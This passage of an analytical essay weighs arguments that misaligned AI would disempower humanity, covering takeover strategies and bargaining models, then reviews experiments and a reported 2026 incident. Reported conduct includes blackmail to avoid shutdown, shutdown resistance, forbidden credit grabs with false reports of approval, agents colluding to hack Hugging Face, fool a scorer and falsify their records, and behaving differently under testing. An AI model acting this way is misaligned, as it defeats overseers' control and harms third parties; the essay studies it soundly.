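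This changes if two of the friends want different toppings and neither will give way. One can be sure of getting anchovies only if the other can't prevent it. Tarsney suggests that power is then at least partly rivalrous, meaning one agent can have more of it only if another has less. He leaves it to later work to establish exactly when a power-seeking agent has reason to disempower others.

Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* covers this step with the single premise that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so an AI with such goals will try to do it. That premise needs support, because it holds only if the AI wants something that people would try to prevent, or needs something that people also need. The AI must also expect to do better by fighting people than by bargaining with them.

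### Threats and resources

In the Noema interview *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom gave two reasons to expect conflict. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would realise that people might switch it off, and that human bodies contain a lot of atoms it could use.

The threat from people matters most while the machine is still weak enough for them to stop it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how a superintelligence might respond. It would hide its intentions, put copies of itself out of reach and build factories that don't depend on people. Then it would remove people's ability to interfere, for example by making sure they couldn't detonate nuclear weapons near its factories. It might be able to do all this without killing everyone, and people would then no longer be a threat.

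The conflict over resources continues even after the machine is secure. People need farmland, water, sunlight and a tolerable climate, and a machine building on a large enough scale could use up or ruin all of these. Human bodies are a minor resource, since all of them together make up less than a ten-trillionth of Earth's mass.

### What a decisive advantage would take

Whether an AI would gain from a conflict depends on how likely it is to win and how much the conflict would destroy. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which people and AIs compete for the world's resources. A war would destroy 20% of the resources, and each side has a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave each of them more than 40%.

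More generally, if the AI wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI. It won't accept less than that in a settlement, so the most people can keep is

1 − *p*(1 − *d*).

In the example, people could keep at most 60% by bargaining. If the AI is 99% likely to win and the war would destroy only 1% of what is at stake, they could keep at most about 2%. An AI with a completely decisive advantage would be certain to win without destroying anything, so people couldn't keep anything by bargaining.

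Salib and Goldstein stress that such an AI would have to be very powerful. It would need cheap weapons that killed people but left everything else intact, and that worked too quickly for people to burn the crops and wreck the power stations first. They suggest that people might build a "dead hand", a system that would automatically destroy whatever AIs valued if AIs took over. If it destroyed half of all resources, even an AI that was 99% likely to win could expect to get only 49.5% of them by fighting. But the system could also ruin the world by accident.

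A settlement also has to last, and an AI that expects to become stronger could agree to one now and break it later. People who foresee this have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think current law makes the problem worse because it treats AIs as property. A company will want to replace an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%, so the first AI has little to lose by resisting. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

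An AI might not have to win a war to take over. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* describes a future in which AIs outnumber people, surpass them in many fields and already run military and economic systems. They could then seize further power from inside the institutions that people would need in order to resist.

### One AI or many

If many AIs had similar strength, none could expect the near-absolute power that would tempt almost any agent. They might also stop one another from attacking people. Bales thinks that whether AIs would join forces depends partly on whether people have anything to offer them, and on whether AIs can make agreements with one another more easily than with people. For example, two AIs might be able to check each other's code before making a deal, but they couldn't check a government's intentions that way.

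The number of AIs can also be misleading, because a thousand copies of one model might behave like one very large agent. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI can reproduce by copying and pasting, and they worry that an AI able to coordinate with many copies of itself would have less reason to cooperate with people.

The essay *On Eating the Sun* gives a reason for concern that applies whether or not AIs cooperate. If they coordinate, they will act like a single agent. Otherwise they will compete, and those with more machines and better technology will have an advantage. An AI that left farmland alone could fall behind one that covered it with solar panels.

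Having several AIs is most reassuring if at least one powerful AI wants people to survive. The others would then have to fight it or bargain with it to get the farmland people need. Bales mentions that AIs which care about human flourishing might set up safeguards for humanity. If none of them cares, people have to hope to be useful to at least one.

### Would AIs rather trade with us?

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could remain useful for a long time, and that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. People and AIs could then make billions of small deals, and the steady gains could be worth more to an AI than a single conquest. They cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people, such as the finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. However, neither group could cheaply replace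 the other with machines, as an AI might be able to replace people.

Their argument relies on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a task while giving up less than someone else would. Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might hire people to maintain its computers, because controlling repair robots would use chips that could otherwise be finding primes. This could remain true however intelligent the AI became.

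Yudkowsky replies in the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the comparative advantage theorem assumes both parties go on existing. Comparative advantage didn't stop people from sending horses to glue factories once there were cars, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats. Nor did it ensure that Europeans would trade with Native Americans rather than take their land. The post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the same distinction between what the theorem proves and what people assume it proves.

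Suppose a person's labour is worth 100 units a day to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would produce 1,000 units a day if machines used them. If the AI can only hire the person or leave them alone, it gains by hiring them at any wage below 100. But if it can take the land and energy, it gains 1,000 and gives up at most 100, so it is at least 900 units a day better off. So trade alone doesn't protect the person. The AI would have reason to leave the land and energy alone only if taking them also made it lose more than 900 units a day, for example through fighting or punishment.

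Even an AI that never stole anything could leave people to starve. A worker who earns 100 units a day can't rent land and energy if machines will pay 1,000 for them. Someone who already owns land and energy can keep using them and still earn the 100. So people would depend more on their property rights than on their wages, and someone would have to enforce those rights against the AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that ordinary courts couldn't enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, since nobody would be left to sue.

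They also accept that if an AI's main constraint is energy, its best strategy may be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive. If the land and energy that support a person are worth only 20 units a day to this AI, and the person's work is worth 100, it gains by keeping the person alive. A very capable AI might also build fusion reactors and no longer be short of energy.

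This seems more likely to protect people for a while than forever. An AI that is short of chips has reason to build more chip factories, which need land and energy. It could also design a robot that does a person's job using less land and energy than the person does. Yudkowsky compares trading with a superintelligence to selling a cookie to a billionaire for $77. Even if the cookie is worth $77 to him, he won't pay that much if he can get the same cookie for less elsewhere.

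The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Salib and Goldstein's proposal is for AIs of moderate power, which would have something to lose in a war and something to gain from human work. They write that "We are dead either way" if AIs are so powerful that neither is true.

### An economist's superintelligence

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic even about a superintelligence that people can't punish. The model's superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and people own the zinc. If people can credibly threaten to punish theft, it will trade. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step:

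- People can't punish the superintelligence, but they can move their zinc production to a rival's territory. It takes only some of the zinc, so that they will stay.
- People can't leave either. It taxes them lightly enough that they keep producing.
- It has only one chance to take anything. People produce just enough to live on, and it pays them in advance to produce more.

In the second case, the superintelligence compares taxing people with taking everything at once. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything in the first period, *s* what it gets in each later period, when people have little reason to produce, and *T* what it gets in each period by taxing them. With a discount factor of δ, taxing is at least as good if

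*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

For example, suppose *S* is 100, *s* is 10 and *T* is 40. The superintelligence will tax people if δ is at least 2/3. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 in total and taking everything is worth 190.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, and warns that making AIs short-sighted to make them safer could backfire by encouraging them to plunder. In this model, the worst outcome occurs only if the superintelligence is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

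But the superintelligence in the model can't replace people with something more productive. Suppose that for a one-off cost of 1,000, it could remove them and build machines that produced 400 units per period on the same land. If δ is 0.9, replacing people would be worth 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000, far more than the 400 it would get by taxing them. Patience would then make the superintelligence more dangerous, because it would replace people if δ were above about 0.64 and plunder them if δ were lower. It would never choose to tax them.

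Thompson answers that people would have a comparative advantage in producing zinc, because the superintelligence would have better uses for its computing power. This raises again the dispute over whether people's work would be worth more than the land and energy they use. The model shows that a powerful and selfish agent may prefer living subjects to dead ones, but it assumes that the subjects are worth keeping.

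### Would a little concern be enough?

A superintelligence would have to want to spare Earth, even if doing so took very little of its resources. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. Some people expect it to spare Earth for this reason. But the same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford it.

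A critic commenting on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, an online copy of the essay, agreed that superintelligences wouldn't leave us the sunlight if they didn't care about us. It is harder to say what they would do if they cared very slightly.

Suppose an AI values our survival as much as a millionth of all the resources it could ever get. That is about 2,200 times what it would lose by letting sunlight reach Earth, so once it was secure, it would let the light through. But it might have to decide much earlier whether to let people live, while they could still fight back or build a rival. If sparing them then reduced its chance of success by even 1 in 1,000, its expected loss would be about a thousand times what our survival was worth to it. An AI that cares only slightly about people is therefore least likely to spare them when they pose the greatest threat to it.

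An AI that cared only whether humanity continued in some form might be satisfied with scanning everyone's brains and storing the data, or with keeping a few hundred people in a reserve. To protect people in a way they would welcome, it would also have to care about what they want.

### What people could lose

Survival isn't the only thing at stake. Thompson accepts that the superintelligence in the model might enslave people, and might give them health care and education if that made them more productive. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

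- *Domination*: AIs have illegitimate power to make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach who sets the team's training with the players' consent has power over them but doesn't dominate them.
- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

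Bales mostly sets aside how bad each form of disempowerment would be. Losing control of society means something different if a cruel dictator had been in charge than if people had been governing themselves. He argues that the most radical forms would require AIs to become extremely powerful, and he thinks the case for expecting that is speculative. He guesses that AIs won't seek power insatiably.

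Permanently incapacitating everyone would clearly be an existential catastrophe, since people could no longer achieve much of what makes their future valuable. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. Salib and Goldstein think people who traded with AIs could become immensely wealthy, and such people might live very well with little say in where civilisation was going. Tarsney notes that someone might regard humanity's loss of power as catastrophic in itself. Others would say it depends on what the AIs did with their power.

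Carlsmith put the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%. That is high for disempowerment in general, but more reasonable for the case he had in mind, where AIs took power in ways nobody intended. Bales points out that disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who care whether humanity survives now make many important decisions. If AIs that didn't care made those decisions instead, people might live comfortably for centuries and then have no way to object when the AIs wanted the land for something else.

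## What have experiments with current AI models shown?

The arguments about survival and power mostly concern machines that nobody has built. Since 2025, researchers have tested parts of these arguments on AI models that people already use. The experiments bear on Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents are likely to pursue convergent means such as survival and resources. They can't show directly whether an agent would go far enough to disempower humanity, because nobody could run that experiment safely.

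### What would count as evidence

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to analyse some data on a rented computer that is set to switch off at five o'clock. At ten to five, the agent disables the shutdown timer. This looks like self-preservation, but it could have a more ordinary explanation. If the user said to finish the analysis whatever happened, the agent was only obeying. The instructions might not have made clear that the timer was off limits. The agent might have treated the situation as a story about a rebellious machine and played that part. Or training might have left it with a habit of keeping computers running.

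An instrumental motive is more likely if nobody asked for the behaviour, it helps with the task, and it becomes rare when it stops helping. For instance, researchers could repeat the test with the analysis already finished. An agent that had disabled the timer just so it could finish its work would leave the timer alone, but an agent acting from habit would disable it again.

Even that result would concern only one task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that showing a behaviour served a particular task doesn't establish that agents with different final goals would converge on it.

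A model that seeks power out of habit rather than calculation could still be dangerous. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training might produce such a habit. A model that was excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a hack served a larger plan could do serious damage while pursuing power it had no realistic chance of gaining.

### Blackmail and shutdown

The debate began with a test that Anthropic described when it released its Claude 4 models in 2025. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and corporate espionage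 even after acknowledging that both were unethical.

Claude threatened blackmail without being asked to, and the threat might have kept it running. But the emails contained a danger, a deadline and a means of blackmail, so the model may have been continuing an obvious story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues add that the models in these experiments behaved differently when they had reason to think they were being tested.

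Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler test on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, the researchers warned it that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

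Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2% when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them that they could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. The resistance also disappeared when they said they were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. That is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive, which would have given the model more reason to resist.

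Thorstad isn't surprised by the original result, since the researchers had told the models to finish a task and hadn't suggested that a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He considers the result weak evidence about catastrophe because it covered one task in which resistance did no significant harm, and because the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came mostly from Grok 4. He suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.

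The last point goes too far. Omohundro expected his "drives" to appear only where nothing counteracts them, and two of those twelve models resisted nearly every time until someone told them not to. But the researchers had asked the models to solve the problems, so obedience and convergence explain the resistance equally well. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to forbid the behaviour clearly and then vary how useful it is.

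### Useful and useless shortcuts

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built such an experiment. An agent works in a simulated company's computer system, which contains policy documents, logs and tools. Each of seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentions. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service running although its team is short of credits. It can reduce the service's costs and request more money, or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to submit analyses before its virtual machine shuts down, and it can either ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In a task about support tickets, the shortcut is to leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

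The researchers ran ten models three times on each of seven tasks under eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They used a program to check the state of the system for signs of the shortcut, so the main result hardly depends on interpreting what the models wrote about their reasons. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%.

Each condition accounts for 210 runs. The researchers give the counts for the baseline and the blocked procedure, and the other counts follow from the total and the differences they report:

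| Condition | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 | 1.4% |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 | 8.1% |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it is useless | 1 | 0.5% |
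| Policy forbids the shortcut, official procedure is blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two conditions in which the policy permitted the shortcut. Agents took it in 17 runs when it helped and in only one when it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. A habit of grabbing credits or disabling timers wouldn't explain that difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 points from the baseline, even though the policy still forbade the shortcut. Vague wording raised it by 4.8 points, so unclear instructions also explain some of the behavior.

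Telling agents that success was critical made no difference. This is compatible with an instrumental explanation, because an agent gains by breaking the rules only if doing so works better than complying. When the official procedure works, complying already achieves the goal, however important the goal is. Higher stakes should matter more when the official procedure is blocked, because the goal's importance could then outweigh a dislike of breaking rules. The experiment tested higher stakes and a blocked procedure only separately.

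A review of the transcripts supported the finding of a deliberate shortcut in 83 cases. In 74 of these cases, the agent had tried the official procedure first. In 69 of them, it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set limits before it acted. For example, when GLM-5.1 was short of credits and the official route was blocked, it took 500 from another team and wrote that finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, but it reported the problem and left the task unfinished.

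Some agents also gave misleading reports. Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no evidence that the models were making coherent strategic plans against people.

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The other six models each took it in 6.5% of their runs or fewer. In a small follow-up where the official procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

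This is good evidence for a modest form of Goal Pursuit. Models sometimes take money, access or extra running time against instructions, and they do it mainly when it helps. But the tasks were short and had no lasting consequences, and three of the seven produced 73 of the 86 cases. The 15.7-point increase also depends partly on how easy the researchers made it to bypass the controls, since an agent could exploit a blocked procedure only if it could bypass them.

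### Power beyond what the task needs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for power-seeking beyond what a task required. They made seven models administrators of a simulated Linux computer and gave them routine jobs, ten in a row in a single conversation. For instance, if an agent was asked to create an account that can only read the system's logs, also giving itself unrestricted access to the computer would count as power-seeking. They looked for five kinds: self-preservation, increased autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment and concealing its actions.

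One experiment varied two kinds of pressure across four conditions and 2,800 tasks. The first was a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and the second was a warning that someone would review its work for shortcuts.

Other language models judged the transcripts, and they tended to be too strict, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the results using cases that people had labelled. For example, if a judge catches every real case but also flags 5% of innocent tasks, then a flag rate of 8% means a true rate of only about 3%. After correction, the rates ranged from 0% to about 5%, depending on the model. In a separate check, the researchers told models to seek power and the judges detected every case, so they probably weren't missing obvious ones.

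These low rates are compatible with the much higher rate that Wiedermann-Möller's team found when it blocked the official procedure. In *SysAdmin*, an agent could always do its job without extra power, so the condition that had the largest effect in the other study was absent.

The researchers also did not classify resistance to changes in goals as power-seeking, and found that this resistance and gaming the tests were both more pronounced than power-seeking. Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes keeping one's final goals, so the figure of 0% to 5% leaves out behaviour relevant to his thesis. But a model that resists a change of task may only be persisting with its first instruction.

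Another study from 2026, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* by Potter and colleagues, is about the shutdown of another AI. Protecting another AI would need a different explanation from self-preservation, unless keeping it running helped with the task. A model might simply favour other AIs, which Huang and colleagues measure separately as "pro-AI bias". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the experiment as a stress test of medium realism, so it is better suited to showing whether the behaviour can occur than how often it would occur in ordinary work.

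### How much can tests predict?

Huang and colleagues tested whether results from many small tests can predict more serious failures. They gave each of 13 models a score for bad motives, including self-preservation and power-seeking, a score for dangerous abilities, and a score for evading monitoring. They then multiplied the three scores because they reasoned that people would lose control of a system only if it had all three traits. If two models both score 0.8 for ability and 0.5 for evasion, but one scores 0.1 for bad motives and the other 0.4, their overall scores are 0.04 and 0.16. The second model's overall score is four times as high, although the two are equally capable.

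The researchers compared these scores with results from 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it completed a harmful objective without a monitoring program catching it. Across the 13 models, the correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. It was weaker, at 0.57, for individual models in individual scenarios. GPT-5.2 failed much less often than Gemini 3 Pro despite having similar abilities, so capability alone didn't determine the result. For the Qwen models, turning on extended reasoning improved their abilities but also raised their scores for bad motives.

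This is useful for comparing models, but the researchers built the scenarios from the same motives, abilities and forms of evasion they had scored. The correlation therefore shows that one set of artificial tests predicts another, and the real world may differ from both.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. None of the studies did well on the last of these. The review judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability.

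The verdict could change, since the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues say their review doesn't disprove the theoretical arguments, because the predicted behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. They also warn that striking results attract more attention than null results, and that they chose studies partly for their influence. As a result, their sample probably makes the evidence for self-preservation look stronger than it is.

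Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it thinks researchers are watching. If it suspects half of the tests, the researchers will measure a rate of 5%. Suspicion could also raise the measured rate, if a model in an obviously fictional scenario does what it thinks the story calls for.

In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered that it might be in a security exercise and took the shortcut anyway. The other ten didn't involve a shortcut. But the researchers could count only suspicions that a model expressed, and they couldn't read reasoning that the provider had encrypted. The low count could therefore mean that the tasks were realistic or that models rarely write down their suspicions.

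Bostrom argues that a misaligned machine would behave well while being tested, which makes the results even harder to interpret. But anyone who uses this argument to dismiss reassuring results should also say what result would count against instrumental convergence, because otherwise no experiment could count against it.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a real company. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another, and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks.

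*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

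The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the "flags" they were supposed to capture. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that stealing solutions was a less important motive, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, from The Decoder, instead describes stealing solutions as the aim.

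The agents acquired passwords, internet access and control of one of OpenAI's internal systems, and developed tools for falsifying the record of their own actions. Nobody had asked them to do this, and their written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained falsified output, though only in small tests. Convergence arguments predict that an agent will want these kinds of resources and freedom from oversight, and the agents sought them to pass a benchmark.

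An agent with an impossible task would fail if it followed the rules, so it had little to lose by breaking them. Agents were in much the same position when Wiedermann-Möller's team blocked their official procedure. The attack also slowed once many of the agents' runs had ended and it had produced nothing useful for fooling the scorer. This fits an instrumental motive, but nobody ran a comparison in which all the tasks were possible or knowledge of the scorer was useless.

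More surprisingly, self-preservation was not always the agents' strongest motive. Some deliberately crashed or ended their own runs to produce information for the others. One coordinating agent appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take such risks. Even an agent that cared only about its own score would sometimes have had nothing to lose by ending its run, for example if it expected the scorer to reject its work anyway. But Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help one another.

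This bears on whether many AIs would keep one another in check. Salib and Goldstein worried that copies of a model might coordinate closely, and these agents did so even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. During the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in. At least one judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

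Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the same investigation, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and aimed most of their deception at the scoring program. He adds that the main model involved was an unreleased one, which the investigators call "highly-persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That figure doesn't show which model was more inclined to attack, because it depends partly on how many agents of each kind found the message board.

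The investigators spent six days working at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or the earlier incidents during training, in which agents had used unauthorised message boards since May. One online critic blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and suggested that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents.

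### What did the attack confirm?

The attack changed some people's minds. The economist Joshua Gans had doubted that events would resemble the paperclip story and had argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says that the investigators' report is that kind of evidence. Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the attack, calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra had initially assumed that it involved only a few agents, or copies that a single agent had created.

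*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) places the Hugging Face hack in a series of incidents that began inside OpenAI in May. It also mentions a similar incident involving Anthropic, documented by the UK AI Security Institute, in which AI agents manipulated people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, called the attack "exactly what has been predicted" and said this was true on more levels at once than he had thought possible.

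Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks such reactions were overblown. Higgins argues that OpenAI hadn't restricted its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking". Poor restrictions help explain how the attack was possible, and OpenAI's impossible tasks help explain why so many agents looked for another way to pass. But both words are still accurate, because the agents were explicitly trying to fool a scorer and broke into another company's servers to do it.

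The incident supports the claim that agents will sometimes seek access and evade oversight on a large scale when this helps them complete a task. It provides much less support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents were working towards a passing score on a benchmark, and the investigators reported no plan to take permanent control of anything. The agents' behaviour also resembles the cheating that training can reward, so some of it may have come from learned habits.

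### Is the thesis too vague to test?

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that people are wrong to treat incidents like this as confirmation of the thesis. Arepo, who doesn't claim to be an expert in the field, thinks writers have defined the thesis so loosely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world, and suspects that a better definition wouldn't help. Even on the most charitable interpretation, Arepo says, its predictions are much worse than we should want from a general model of AI behaviour. Arepo groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any data, which have usually failed. Arepo worries that people who rely on the thesis will neglect better ways to help, or even justify warlike and nationalistic policies.

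One defence of the thesis is that it describes the world, so it doesn't have to describe the psychology of machines. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* attributes this view to Zack M. Davis, who calls instrumental convergence a fact about the space of possible plans. For example, more computing power helps with many projects whether or not any machine tries to get it. This view makes the thesis coherent but defends only Goal Realization. The paper argues that nobody can predict bad outcomes without taking a position on how AI systems tend to choose between plans. Its author doesn't conclude that advanced AI is safe.

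Thorstad's distinction between the three strengths of the claim also answers part of the charge of vagueness, because people can state Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit separately and look for different evidence for each. Arepo has a stronger case against writers who use evidence for one as if it supported another. For example, an agent taking 500 credits from another team is some evidence for Goal Pursuit, but hardly any for the claim that superintelligences would disempower humanity.

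The controlled experiments show that instrumental convergence can yield testable predictions once someone specifies an agent's task and options. If agents take shortcuts as a means to finishing their tasks, they should take fewer when the shortcuts are useless and more when nothing else works. *Instrumental Choices* reported both results. If the agents had simply misunderstood the policy, blocking the official procedure should have made much less difference.

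But the thesis doesn't explain why the rate was 17.6% when the official procedure was blocked, or why two Gemini models took the shortcut in about one run in six while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. These differences presumably come from how the companies trained the models, so the thesis alone is far from enough to predict how often an agent will misbehave.

The agents that ended their own runs during the Hugging Face attack are a harder case for a defender of instrumental convergence. The defender can say that survival is only a means, and that these agents gave it up because something else served their purposes better. This fits Bostrom's cautious claim about survival. But if the agents had fought to keep running, the defender could have cited that as confirmation. To avoid explaining every outcome after the fact, a defender has to say beforehand what the agents want and what they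 would lose by stopping. Someone who had predicted that agents with impossible tasks would try to tamper with their scorer could fairly count the attack as a successful prediction. A general expectation that AIs would seek power deserves less credit, because many other incidents would have fitted it equally well.
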